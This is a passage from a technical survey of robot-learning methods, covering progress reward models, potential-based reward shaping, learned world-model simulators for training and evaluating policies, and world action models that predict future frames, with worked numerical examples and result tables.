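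A Franka arm then practised with π0 as the starting policy and Robometer as the reward model. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, against 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so only the gap on the two-stage task is clearly larger than chance. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the mistake. The test was hard for RoboReward because it was trained to score finished episodes and here also had to decide when a run was finished. People still had to put the objects back after each run.

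### Why elapsed time is a poor label

GVL and Robometer both treat elapsed time as progress in successful demonstrations. This is roughly right when a skilled operator works steadily. But if a robot hovers for fifteen seconds before it touches the cup, the task does not advance during that time. If it then drops the cup, the task goes back to the start while elapsed time keeps increasing. A model trained on elapsed time may learn that progress rises whenever an arm has been moving for a while.

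*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example in which a robot had to put a fork in a yellow box. The robot lifted the fork, which the paper's annotation counts as 70% progress, and then dropped it outside the box, which counts as 0%. The paper's model lowered its estimate from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's estimate was 71% after the drop.

Yuheng estimates progress by comparing the current camera image with a few keyframes. The user picks these from one successful demonstration and gives each a percentage. For the cup, these might be 0% for the cup on the table, 30% for the cup in the gripper, 80% for the cup above the shelf and 100% for the cup on the shelf. The model assigns each keyframe a probability, and the progress estimate is the average of the percentages, weighted by those probabilities. If the model puts 0.2 on the second keyframe and 0.8 on the third, the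 estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70%.

The demonstration need not come from the same robot. Given four frames of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate, Yuheng tracked the same task when a robot gripper and a five-fingered robot hand performed it, including a trial in which the cucumber fell.

To create the training labels, large general-purpose models wrote a scoring guide for each task and then scored the frames of 16,321 runs, including failures. Robometer used about 65 times as many runs. The team tested the resulting model on 1,101 runs of 90 new tasks, and 60% of the runs failed. The agreement score averages how often a model correctly orders two moments from the same run, how often it correctly orders two moments from different runs, and how often its final score falls in the right third of the scale.

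| Model | Reference images | Agreement | Average progress error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuheng 27B | keyframes | 75.7% | 9.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | keyframes | 75.5% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng 4B | keyframes | 73.3% | 11.3 |
| Robometer 4B | none | 63.5% | 22.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | none | 61.3% | 18.5 |

Yuheng had two advantages over the older reward models. It received keyframes, which they can't use, and the test labels, though checked and corrected by people, came from the same annotation procedure as its training labels. GPT-6-Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, received the same keyframes and did almost as well overall, and it was slightly better at judging how runs ended (80.9% against 78.7%). A general-purpose model with a few reference pictures may therefore be a good enough judge where its cost and speed are acceptable.

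A version of Yuheng trained on elapsed time reached 62.7% agreement with 4 billion parameters but only 58.5% with 27 billion. It was trained only on successful runs, because elapsed time gives no sensible label for a failure. Comparing it with the main version therefore doesn't separate the effect of better labels from that of more varied data.

Yuheng judges each image separately, so it can confuse opening with closing, or miss a stirring motion. It also needs a demonstration of every new task, and Liu and colleagues have not yet used it to train a robot.

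### Turning progress into a reward

A robot that receives its estimated progress as the reward at every step can learn to avoid finishing the task. Suppose progress is 0.5 with the cup in the gripper, 0.8 with the cup above the shelf and 1 when the task is complete. A robot that finishes in three steps collects 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.3. A robot that holds the cup above the shelf for twenty steps collects 20 × 0.8 = 16, so it does best by never finishing. In a well-known case from 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, because it collected extra reward each time round.

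Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a different bonus avoids this. For any function Φ that scores situations, replace the reward r with

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The robot receives the change in the score from one situation s to the next, s', instead of the score itself. This is called *potential-based shaping*, and the value bonus in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors* has this form.

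Suppose the discount γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0.1 when the cup is on the table, 0.5 when it is in the gripper and 0.8 when it is above the shelf. Φ must be 0 once the run ends.

| Step | Shaping term | Discount | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table to gripper | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 1 | 0.350 |
| Gripper to above the shelf | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.198 |
| Onto the shelf, run ends | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.81 | −0.648 |
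| Total | | | −0.100 |

The total is exactly −Φ(s₀), the negative of the score at the start, because the middle terms cancel:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every run that starts with the cup on the table loses the same 0.1, whatever the robot does, so the best policy doesn't change. Errors in Φ also cancel. If the model wrongly scored the grip at 0.9, the contributions would be 0.710, −0.162 and −0.648, which still add up to −0.1. The robot gets feedback earlier, because it receives 0.35 for a good grasp immediately instead of waiting for the cup to reach the shelf.

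Potential-based shaping would have given the bicycle no net bonus for riding in loops, because the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero when there is no discounting (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). It is also the only kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

The guarantee covers only the shaping terms. Liu and colleagues propose using Yuheng's progress estimate as Φ and adding a final bonus when the estimate passes a threshold. Because the bonus depends on that estimate, a robot could still earn it by making an unfinished task look finished. Even with the guarantee, a poor Φ can slow learning.

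### Large Reward Models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much a policy gains from several of these judges. They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL 8B, one to estimate progress in steps of 10%, one to judge whether the task is complete, and one to decide which of two frames is closer to the goal. The training labels again came from elapsed time.

The starting policy was π0.5, already trained on demonstrations. It practised in the simulator ManiSkill3, and each judge scored every tenth step.

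| Reward during practice | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

These differences are small and each figure comes from one trained policy, so the new progress model's 3.3-point gain could be due to chance. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which left little room for a good reward model to show an advantage. TOPReward's result is more informative, because training with it apparently made the policy worse despite its excellent value-order correlation. Wu and colleagues used the progress score itself as the reward, so the shaping guarantee does not apply. The sum of their three rewards gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

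A progress query took about 0.36 seconds. Comparing two frames took seven seconds because the model wrote out its reasoning first. The slower judges are therefore easier to use after the robot has finished moving.

Wu and colleagues did this on real robots. They collected 60 runs of the starting policy on each of four tasks and scored them with the progress model. They then retrained the policy by imitation on extra copies of the best runs and shortened versions of the middling ones, leaving out the worst. Each figure is the number of successes in 60 trials.

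| Task | Starting policy | Scored by untrained Qwen3-VL | Scored by Large Reward Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Across all four tasks, the success rate rose from 34% to 65% with the trained judge and to 48% with the untrained one. The untrained judge made the policy much worse at opening the drawer, as one would expect if it often mistook failures for successes. No version of the experiment had people pick out the successful runs, so it doesn't show how much the progress scores add beyond a simple human verdict.

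## Practising and testing inside a learned simulator

A reward model saves people the work of scoring, but the robot still has to make every attempt itself, and someone has to put the objects back between attempts. Amin and colleagues' espresso robot made 843 practice runs of up to 200 seconds each, or up to about 47 hours in total.

A world model can generate many runs at once, and nothing breaks when a simulated grasp fails. Some researchers therefore think a world model is most useful before a robot starts work, as a place to train and test policies. The model's speed then matters less, because the trained policy runs without it.

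### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

When a policy *trains in imagination*, it practises on situations that a world model generates. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. A reward model and often a critic score the imagined run. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a Doom game in 2018, and Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents took the method much further. The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human recordings, but it also had to play the real game for up to 100 million steps. A robot arm that makes 15 movements a second would need eleven weeks of nonstop motion to take that many steps.

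Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the model. During practice, a penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from the imitation stage, which served as a prior in the strict sense. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in only seven of 1,000 hour-long games (0.7%), but no earlier agent had obtained them by learning from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a VLA that imitated the same players. The team also trained the world model on robot recordings. People could steer the simulated arm to flip a bowl or move a towel, but the team did not train a robot policy inside the model.

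### How WEAVER joins the three models

*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* uses a world model, a reward model and a critic together on a real Franka arm, with π0.5 as the starting policy. The world model has 928 million parameters and predicts latents by denoising, as DreamZero does. At each step it receives

- the latents of the two most recent moments (the *history*)
- six older latents, spaced five steps apart (the *memory*)
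- the candidate action chunk.

The memory helps when an object goes out of view. If the gripper hides the cup in the latest images, an older image still shows it, so the model can keep the cup where it was. The latents cover the views from an external camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's joint positions and gripper width. The team found the joint and gripper readings critical for soft objects, because the outcome depends on exactly where the arm is and how far the gripper has closed.

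The reward model is a small network, or *head*, that reads the predicted latents and the instruction. To train it, the team ran Robometer, the reward model that learns partly from comparisons, on the Droid recordings and subtracted 1 from its progress scores. A robot holding a cup above the shelf at 80% progress therefore receives −0.2 at every step, so it has no reason to wait, unlike the robot that collected progress scores by never finishing. Scoring takes less than a thousandth of a second because the head reads the latents directly, without the system having to turn them into images and query a large model.

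The training target for the critic V is the *λ-return*, which the team computes backwards from the end of a window of k steps:

v_t = R(z_t) + γ[(1 − λ)V(z_{t+1}) + λv_{t+1}], with v_{t+k} = V(z_{t+k})

R is the reward head, z a latent and γ the discount. The setting λ determines how much the target relies on the critic's own estimates inside the window. Take γ = 1, λ = 0.5 and a window of two steps, in which the rewards are −0.6 and −0.5. The critic's estimates are −3.0 after one step and −2.0 after two. Working backwards, the target after one step is −0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5, and the target at the start is

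−0.6 + 0.5 × (−3.0) + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −3.35

With λ = 0, the target would be −3.6, one reward plus the critic's next estimate. With λ = 1, it would be −3.1, both rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end. The team uses λ = 0.95, so the targets depend mostly on the rewards.

### Testing policies in a model

The team tested the world model on five tasks: stacking bowls, putting a bag of chips on a plate, putting a marker into a cup, putting a towel into a basket, and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. For each task, they recorded 50 runs of π0.5 to fine-tune the world model and further runs to test it. They replayed the actions from the test runs inside the world model, and people judged from the predicted video whether each imagined run had succeeded. The team compared the imagined success rates with the real ones, using 20 trials per task.

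Two measures are common in such comparisons. *Pearson correlation* is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the real and predicted success rates of each policy, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the mistakes in a ranking are. For each policy, one finds every other policy that the model ranks on the wrong side of it and records the largest real gap in success rate among those pairs, or 0 if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these numbers, so lower is better.

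Suppose two world models predict the success rates of three policies.

| Policy | Real | World model X | World model Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 60% |

World model X's estimates are 40 points too low for every policy, yet their correlation with the real results is exactly 1 and their MMRV is 0. World model Y's estimates are never more than 10 points off, but they rank B and C in the wrong order. The true scores of B and C differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10 to the MMRV and A contributes 0, giving a mean of 0.067. Y's correlation is 0.65. X is better for choosing among the policies, but Y is better for judging whether the best one is reliable enough to install.

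WEAVER's results also depend on the measure. The last column is the root-mean-square error, the typical size of the gap between imagined and real success rates.

| World model | Correlation | MMRV | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier model | 0.55 | 0.215 | 41 points |
| WEAVER, trained on Droid only | 0.56 | 0.155 | 36 points |
| WEAVER, fine-tuned on the tasks | 0.86 | 0.035 | 19 points |

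The fine-tuned model orders results well but is much worse at predicting how often a policy will succeed. Nearly all of the gain in correlation came from fine-tuning on the 250 real runs. The paper's main text gives the headline correlation of 0.87 as Pearson's, but the appendix lists 0.863 for Pearson and 0.870 for Spearman, which compares ranks.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because the policy never reacted to the imagined images. The actions came from real robot runs whose outcomes were already known, so the experiment shows that the model can reproduce the outcomes of known movements. Skipping the real trials would require the policy to act on the model's predictions, where one wrong image can lead to a wrong movement and then to a worse image.

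In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views from the current images and the robot's planned poses. Eight versions of a VLA then controlled a simulated two-armed robot for eight seconds at a time, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored the videos. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

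Choromanski and colleagues also tested conditions that the policies had not met in training. They used an image editor to change the first frame, for example by adding a large toy or replacing the object to grasp, and let Veo continue from there. Then they rebuilt the scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most, followed by a changed background and then distracting toys. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but with only four kinds of change, there were few points to correlate. The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. It often reached for a familiar one instead, such as a banana when the instruction named a pink brush.

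The method seems most valuable for tests that would be dangerous to run. In one imagined scene, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. A model that can find such cases is useful even if its predicted success rates are inaccurate, because people can check each case afterwards. But it can't show that a policy is safe, because it still has trouble simulating small objects and contact. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

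### Training on imagined runs

To improve a policy, WEAVER samples several action sequences from the same starting point, predicts where each one leads, and computes its advantage over H steps. It uses the earlier formula, with predicted latents in place of real observations and later rewards discounted by γ. Suppose γ is 1, H is 2 and the value at the start is −3.3. In one imagined run the gripper closes on the cup, with rewards of −0.6 and −0.5 and a final value of −1.8, so the advantage is −2.9 + 3.3 = 0.4. In another it misses, with rewards of −0.7 and −0.7 and a final value of −3.4, so the advantage is −1.5. WEAVER keeps only the best run from each starting point, and only if its advantage exceeds 0.1. The policy then learns to imitate the runs that were kept.

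With 1,000 imagined segments per task, π0.5's success rate on the real arm rose by 38%. Real segments filtered by advantage in the same way did 4% better than imagined ones, and a mixture of both did 11% better than real segments alone. With about 20 trials per task, the 4% and 11% differences could be due to chance. On the bean-pouring task, success kept rising as the number of imagined segments grew from 1,000 to 2,000 to 5,000, and eventually passed the result with real data.

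The paper does not state whether these gains are percentage points or relative improvements. For a policy that succeeds 40% of the time, a 38% gain would mean a success rate of 78% if it is in percentage points and about 55% if it is relative.

Only the last stage took place without real-world interaction, although the paper describes the improvement as achieved without it. The world model first learned from 50 real runs of π0.5 on each of the same five tasks. This is a modest amount of data, since no run lasted much more than 40 seconds, and a model that turns half an hour of recordings per task into thousands of useful examples would be worth having. But these results don't show that the model could do the same for a task the robot has never attempted.

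WEAVER's third use is best-of-N selection while the robot works, which ranks four candidate chunks by predicted advantage. This raised the success rate by 14% according to the abstract and 15% according to the results section, and it is again unclear whether these are percentage points. Each decision takes about 1.45 seconds, nearly all for prediction. The gain is smaller than that from training, which the team attributes to the short time available and to looking only one chunk ahead.

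### Short imagined steps in RISE

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use one network to predict what will happen and another to judge how good it is, because they think the two problems need different designs. The first, the *dynamics model*, is a video generator further trained to follow robot actions. It produces 25 frames from several cameras in under two seconds, whereas NVIDIA's Cosmos takes over ten minutes. To make the video depend on the actions, they filled each training batch with many different actions from only a few tasks. Because the scenes in a batch hardly vary, the network has to use the actions to tell the examples apart.

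Their *value model* starts from π0.5 and learns in two ways. It estimates progress from elapsed time in demonstrations, and it also learns from successful and failed runs, which end with +1 and −1. The second signal makes it drop when a zipper jams or a grasp slips, which elapsed time alone would miss. The advantage of an action chunk is the average value of the H predicted images minus the present value:

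A = [V(ô_{t+1}) + … + V(ô_{t+H})]/H − V(o_t)

If the present value is 0.50 and the predicted values are 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64, the advantage is the mean of the predictions minus the present value, 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08. Scoring a chunk this way doesn't require generating video of the rest of the task, which matters because errors in generated video accumulate. The team chains at most two chunks from each recorded starting point.

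The policy trains on the imagined chunks much as in RECAP, but with ten levels of advantage instead of a yes/no label. On the real robot, it receives the top level as input. Each result below comes from 20 trials with a two-armed robot.

| Method | Sorting bricks on a moving belt | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, demonstrations only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| RECAP, applied to π0.5 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
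| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The gaps are large and consistent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, and training RECAP for longer did not close them. But this version of RECAP started from π0.5, which, unlike π\*0.6, had not already trained on advantage labels, so the table doesn't show that RISE would beat Physical Intelligence's own system.

On the brick task, the policy succeeded in 35% of trials when it trained on real recordings alone. Adding imagined actions from recorded situations raised this to 40%, and letting the policy continue from the situations it had imagined raised it to 70%. The full method scored 85% in the main comparison, but chance could produce the difference from 70% in 20 trials. The benefit of imagined practice seems to come mostly from situations that the recordings don't contain.

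The method makes better use of real robot data but still needs a lot of it. In a separate test, success was 50% when real recordings made up 60% of the training mix, but 5% when they made up 10%. A longer version of the paper, *RISE* (2026), lists between 2,286 and 3,063 human demonstrations for each task, plus 507 to 610 runs of the policy.

### Whole imagined attempts in World-Gymnast

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, let the model generate the whole attempt instead. Their policy, a version of OpenVLA, makes eight attempts at the same task from the same starting image, each up to 40 steps long. GPT-4o then judges from the video whether each attempt succeeded, with a score r of 1 or 0. The advantage of an attempt is

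A = (r − average of the eight scores) / (their standard deviation)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.46, so each success gets +1.62 and each failure −0.54. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the team discards the group.

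This needs no critic, but it gives every action in an attempt the same score, even when a drop follows a good grasp. RISE can score the grasp chunk and the drop chunk separately.

A new task requires only a picture and an instruction, so practice is easy to vary. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to add clutter to the starting pictures and wrote new instructions for objects already in view. They then tested the main policy on a real WidowX arm, with about 50 trials per task.

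| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The 18-fold improvement claimed in the abstract is the rise from the starting policy's 4% success to 72% in the third row. World-Gymnast raised success at opening the drawer by 18 percentage points but did not change success at closing it. Extra practice from a picture of the closing task raised success on that task to 100%, but generally made the policy worse at the other tasks. Fine-tuning the world model on about 100 real runs per task, between rounds of practice, brought success at closing the drawer to 95%.

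Imitating imagined successes barely helped here, though a similar method worked for WEAVER. Perhaps the difference is that the WEAVER team had tuned its model on the tasks and chose short segments by advantage, while Sharma and colleagues kept whole attempts that GPT-4o had approved. If the model shows a grasp succeeding without contact, or GPT-4o mistakes a failure for a success, the policy learns to imitate a mistake. A policy that practises by reinforcement learning may instead learn to exploit the model's errors, and Sharma and colleagues recommend rigorous safety checks before deploying such a policy.

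### The rival: rebuilding the scene

SIMPLER, in the fourth column, is a conventional simulator. People build the robot, the objects and the scene in software, and a physics engine computes the motion. Objects don't vanish when the gripper hides them, and the program can check exactly where the cup is, so no learned model is needed to judge success. However, somebody has to build each scene. Choromanski and colleagues add that soft objects are hard to simulate accurately, and that making the images look real can take months.

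World-Gymnast did better than the SIMPLER policy on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had practised in replicas of the test scenes. This is good evidence that practice in a learned simulator can transfer better to a real robot than practice in SIMPLER, but it doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, because the two policies learned from different rewards. The starting policy almost never completed most tasks in SIMPLER, so Sharma and colleagues rewarded partial progress there.

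World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) argues for a modern version of the conventional approach. In July 2026 the company took over SceniX, which turns real robot tasks into simulations. Its engineers record the robot, the cameras, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuild them as an interactive scene. They vary the lighting, clutter, friction, camera position and arrangement of objects to produce thousands of versions of one task. World Labs argues that even internet-scale video doesn't cover such variation systematically, and points to self-driving cars, whose developers train on both real driving and simulation.

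World Labs reports that policies trained entirely in these scenes, without real training data, worked on several kinds of real robot and ran for hours. It also reports that tests in simulation predicted which policies would do better on the real robot and where they would fail. World Labs is promoting its own technology, but if the results hold up, they go further than those of WEAVER or RISE, whose policies started from real robot data. SIMPLER dates from 2024, so its poor results against World-Gymnast are weak evidence about simulations built this way.

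The two approaches are also converging. World Labs uses generative models to create the surroundings and combines several modelling techniques to suit the task. A flexible cable, for instance, may need a different technique from a rigid box. Both kinds of simulator are still limited by what people have recorded or thought to vary, so neither is likely to include surprises such as the cardboard sheets that stuck together.

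## Does the robot need to imagine the future when it acts?

Most world action models (WAMs) predict the future while they control the robot, unlike a policy that uses a learned simulator only for training. Generating the predicted images takes most of their computing time. Engineers can skip this step without making the robot worse if the benefit comes from having learned to predict, but not if it comes from predicting while the robot acts.

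### What learning to predict contributes

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) separated the two effects by training four versions of one policy. Each version joins the five-billion-parameter video generator Wan to a one-billion-parameter network that outputs actions. Three versions learn to predict future frames of the robot recordings as well as the actions. In the Fast-WAM version, the action network reads the video network's features of the current camera image but never those of future frames, even in training, so the robot can act without generating future frames. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks, with two arms in RoboTwin and one in LIBERO.

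| Version | Learns to predict robot video | Generates the future when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-WAM | yes | no | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | yes | yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | yes | yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | no | no | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating future video raised or lowered the averages by about a point, while removing video training lowered them by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO. The version without video training still starts from Wan, so it has learned from video in general and lacks only practice at predicting what the robot's own cameras will see. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per decision, while the version that generates video first took 810.

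The team also tested the policies on a real robot that folded towels, after training on 60 hours of demonstrations. The version without video training succeeded in only 10% of trials. The other three performed similarly to one another. Of these, the version that generated video first had the highest success rate, and Fast-WAM finished faster. But π0.5, which had already trained on data from many robots, beat them all on both success rate and speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says the real-world evidence for Fast-WAM's approach "remains limited", which is fair because the test covered one task on one robot.

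The video-trained versions also had the advantage of learning about both images and actions from each training example. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by fixing the number of training examples and using each one for a single purpose. Its policy is a VLA that predicts no future when it acts. The policy learns actions from some examples, and from the rest it learns to predict either features of a later image or a *latent action*, a compact code for how the image changes.

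The policy succeeded in 96.5% of LIBERO trials when every example trained it to predict actions, and in 98.15% when about half trained it to predict Wan's features of the later image instead. On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, all three kinds of image feature tested beat training on actions alone, but latent actions never did.

The best split of training examples between predicting features and predicting actions depended on the benchmark. On CALVIN, where a simulated robot attempts five tasks in a row, the policy completed 4.52 tasks on average when three quarters of the examples were used to predict V-JEPA 2's features, compared with 4.31 when it trained on actions alone. On LIBERO, using that share for prediction lowered the success rate for every prediction target tested. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of prediction, because the network receives the recorded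 actions while it learns to predict future features, so those examples teach it something about actions too.

Learning to predict helps even when it leaves fewer examples for learning to act. *W2A* (2026) uses a video model only as a teacher. A separate action network learns to reproduce the video model's internal representations, so the robot doesn't run a video model when it acts.

### Tests under unfamiliar conditions

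Fast-WAM's simulated tests covered tasks the policies had been trained on. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) kept Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings but tested it under less familiar conditions. The study's two versions differ only in whether the action network has access to the future frames, which the model generates together with the actions.

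| Test | Future generated | No future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed camera, lighting, objects or wording (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, with no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, shown in video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

To test new tasks, the team withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks, trained on the other three, and repeated this for each group. The last row has the largest gap, probably because video without actions trains only the video network. If the action network can't read the predicted future, most of what the video network has learned about the new task doesn't affect the robot's actions.

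*Faster-WAM* had raised a similar objection a month earlier. It computes its representation of the future once and reuses it at every step when denoising the actions.

### Preparing a prediction without producing it

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of the future the model had to generate. In the version that generates the future, they ran the video network for only some of its ten denoising steps, then held its features fixed while the action network finished. When the video network runs for one step, its input still has pure noise in place of the future frames. Yet on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, one step gave a success rate 26 points higher than the no-future version's under changed conditions and 90 points higher on new tasks shown in video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test and slightly lowered the success rate under changed conditions.

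This makes sense because the first denoising step already requires a prediction. When the frames are all noise, the video network must use the current image and the instruction to predict how the scene will unfold. Its internal features contain this prediction before it has generated any frames, so the action network can use them directly. Replacing the noise with zeros cut success on new tasks shown in video from 97.2% to 9.8%, presumably because the network had never learned to make predictions from zeros.

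Their own policy, Simple-WAM, uses one pass over noise and sees pure noise in half of its training examples. It takes 74.7 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 286.9 for full generation and 62.0 with no future. Let V be the time for one pass of the video network with future frames, C the time for a pass over the current image alone, and A the time for one action step. Then

- full generation: 10V + 10A = 286.9
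- one pass over noise: V + 10A = 74.7
- no future: C + 10A = 62.0

If nothing else takes time, V is about 24 milliseconds, A about 5 and C about 11. The video passes therefore take up more than 80% of full generation time, and Simple-WAM runs only one of them.

Simple-WAM succeeded in 79.5% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for full generation, though π0.5, which was trained on much broader robot data, reached 84.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar camera view or background degrades generated video but not noise. They also tested the three designs on a real two-armed robot, with 30 runs per task and partial credit for subtasks.

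| Real robot | No future | Future generated | Simple-WAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four familiar tasks | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 25.2% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 37.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| New task, shown in video without actions | 10.0% | 68.9% | 87.8% |

The new task was to store objects in a given order. The robot had already practised storing blocks and moving objects in a given order, so the last row is probably better evidence that it can recombine skills than that it can learn an entirely new one.

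### When one pass over noise fails

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, trained an action network on features from one pass over random noise, much as Simple-WAM does. This worked as well as full generation on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks. But when policies were trained on the Droid recordings and tested on simulated Droid tasks, it succeeded in less than 3% of trials, against 96.7% for full generation.

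The earlier denoising example suggests why. Its best guess from pure noise was 6 cm, the average of the movements to the cup's handle (8 cm) and rim (4 cm). When nearly all recordings of a task look alike, the average is close to what happens. Droid's recordings vary far more, and Kapoor and colleagues found that on Droid, futures generated from random noise differed from the recorded ones more than ten times as much as on LIBERO. A second problem arises in training. The noise may lead to a video of a rim grasp while the recorded actions go to the handle, and the action network then learns to ignore the generated future.

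iWAM keeps the single pass but changes what the video network learns. Instead of the direction at one moment, it learns the average direction over the whole path from noise to clean frames. In the cup example, noise draws below zero lead to the rim and draws above zero to the handle. From a draw of −2, a standard network's first guess is still 6 cm, but a network that knows the average direction, +6, can jump straight to 4 cm. Its features therefore represent one particular future. The network also learns the reverse path. In training, the team uses it to find the noise that leads to each recorded future, so the features match the recorded actions.

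| Droid-trained policy, unfamiliar scenes | No future | Future generated | iWAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three simulated tasks | 9.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Three real tasks, 20 trials each | 13.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

iWAM was about six times faster than full generation, and the five points between them on the real robot could easily be due to chance. The no-future policy is clearly worse. Asked to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three, and it sometimes picked up unrelated objects.

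*Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar conclusion with a different method. Its system, FRED, trains the video network so that its features from noise resemble those that a slowly updated copy computes from the real future frames. FRED also receives a few past frames. On a long Droid task with a real arm, a plain single-pass policy made 17% progress, Fast-WAM 27% and FRED 47%. A 14-billion-parameter version of FRED made 82%, compared with 62% for DreamZero, which starts from the same model but generates video and takes eight times as long per decision.

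They also trained several variants of one policy in a simulated kitchen. Across these variants, success had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the robot's upcoming motion could be predicted from the features from noise, and only 0.17 with the quality of the video the network could generate in one step. Neither number is precise with so few variants, but the gap suggests that making the predicted video look better is a poor way to improve a policy of this kind.

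### When the imagined future makes the action worse

Fast-WAM's averages also hide large differences between tasks. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, while the versions that generated the future did so in 52% and 50%. To study such differences, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-WAM*, used a single model that can run with or without generating the future, so that training differences could not affect the comparison. Generating the future raised average success by 0.8 points on LIBERO and lowered it by 0.8 on RoboTwin. It made almost no difference on most of RoboTwin's 50 tasks, but it lowered success by 54 points on pressing the stapler and 34 on placing a can in a basket. On LIBERO's long tasks, it raised success by 2.4 points.

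To measure the effect on a single decision, the team compares both actions with the expert's. For one number, such as the gripper's position, the usefulness of the future is

u = (a\* − a₀)² − (a\* − a₁)²

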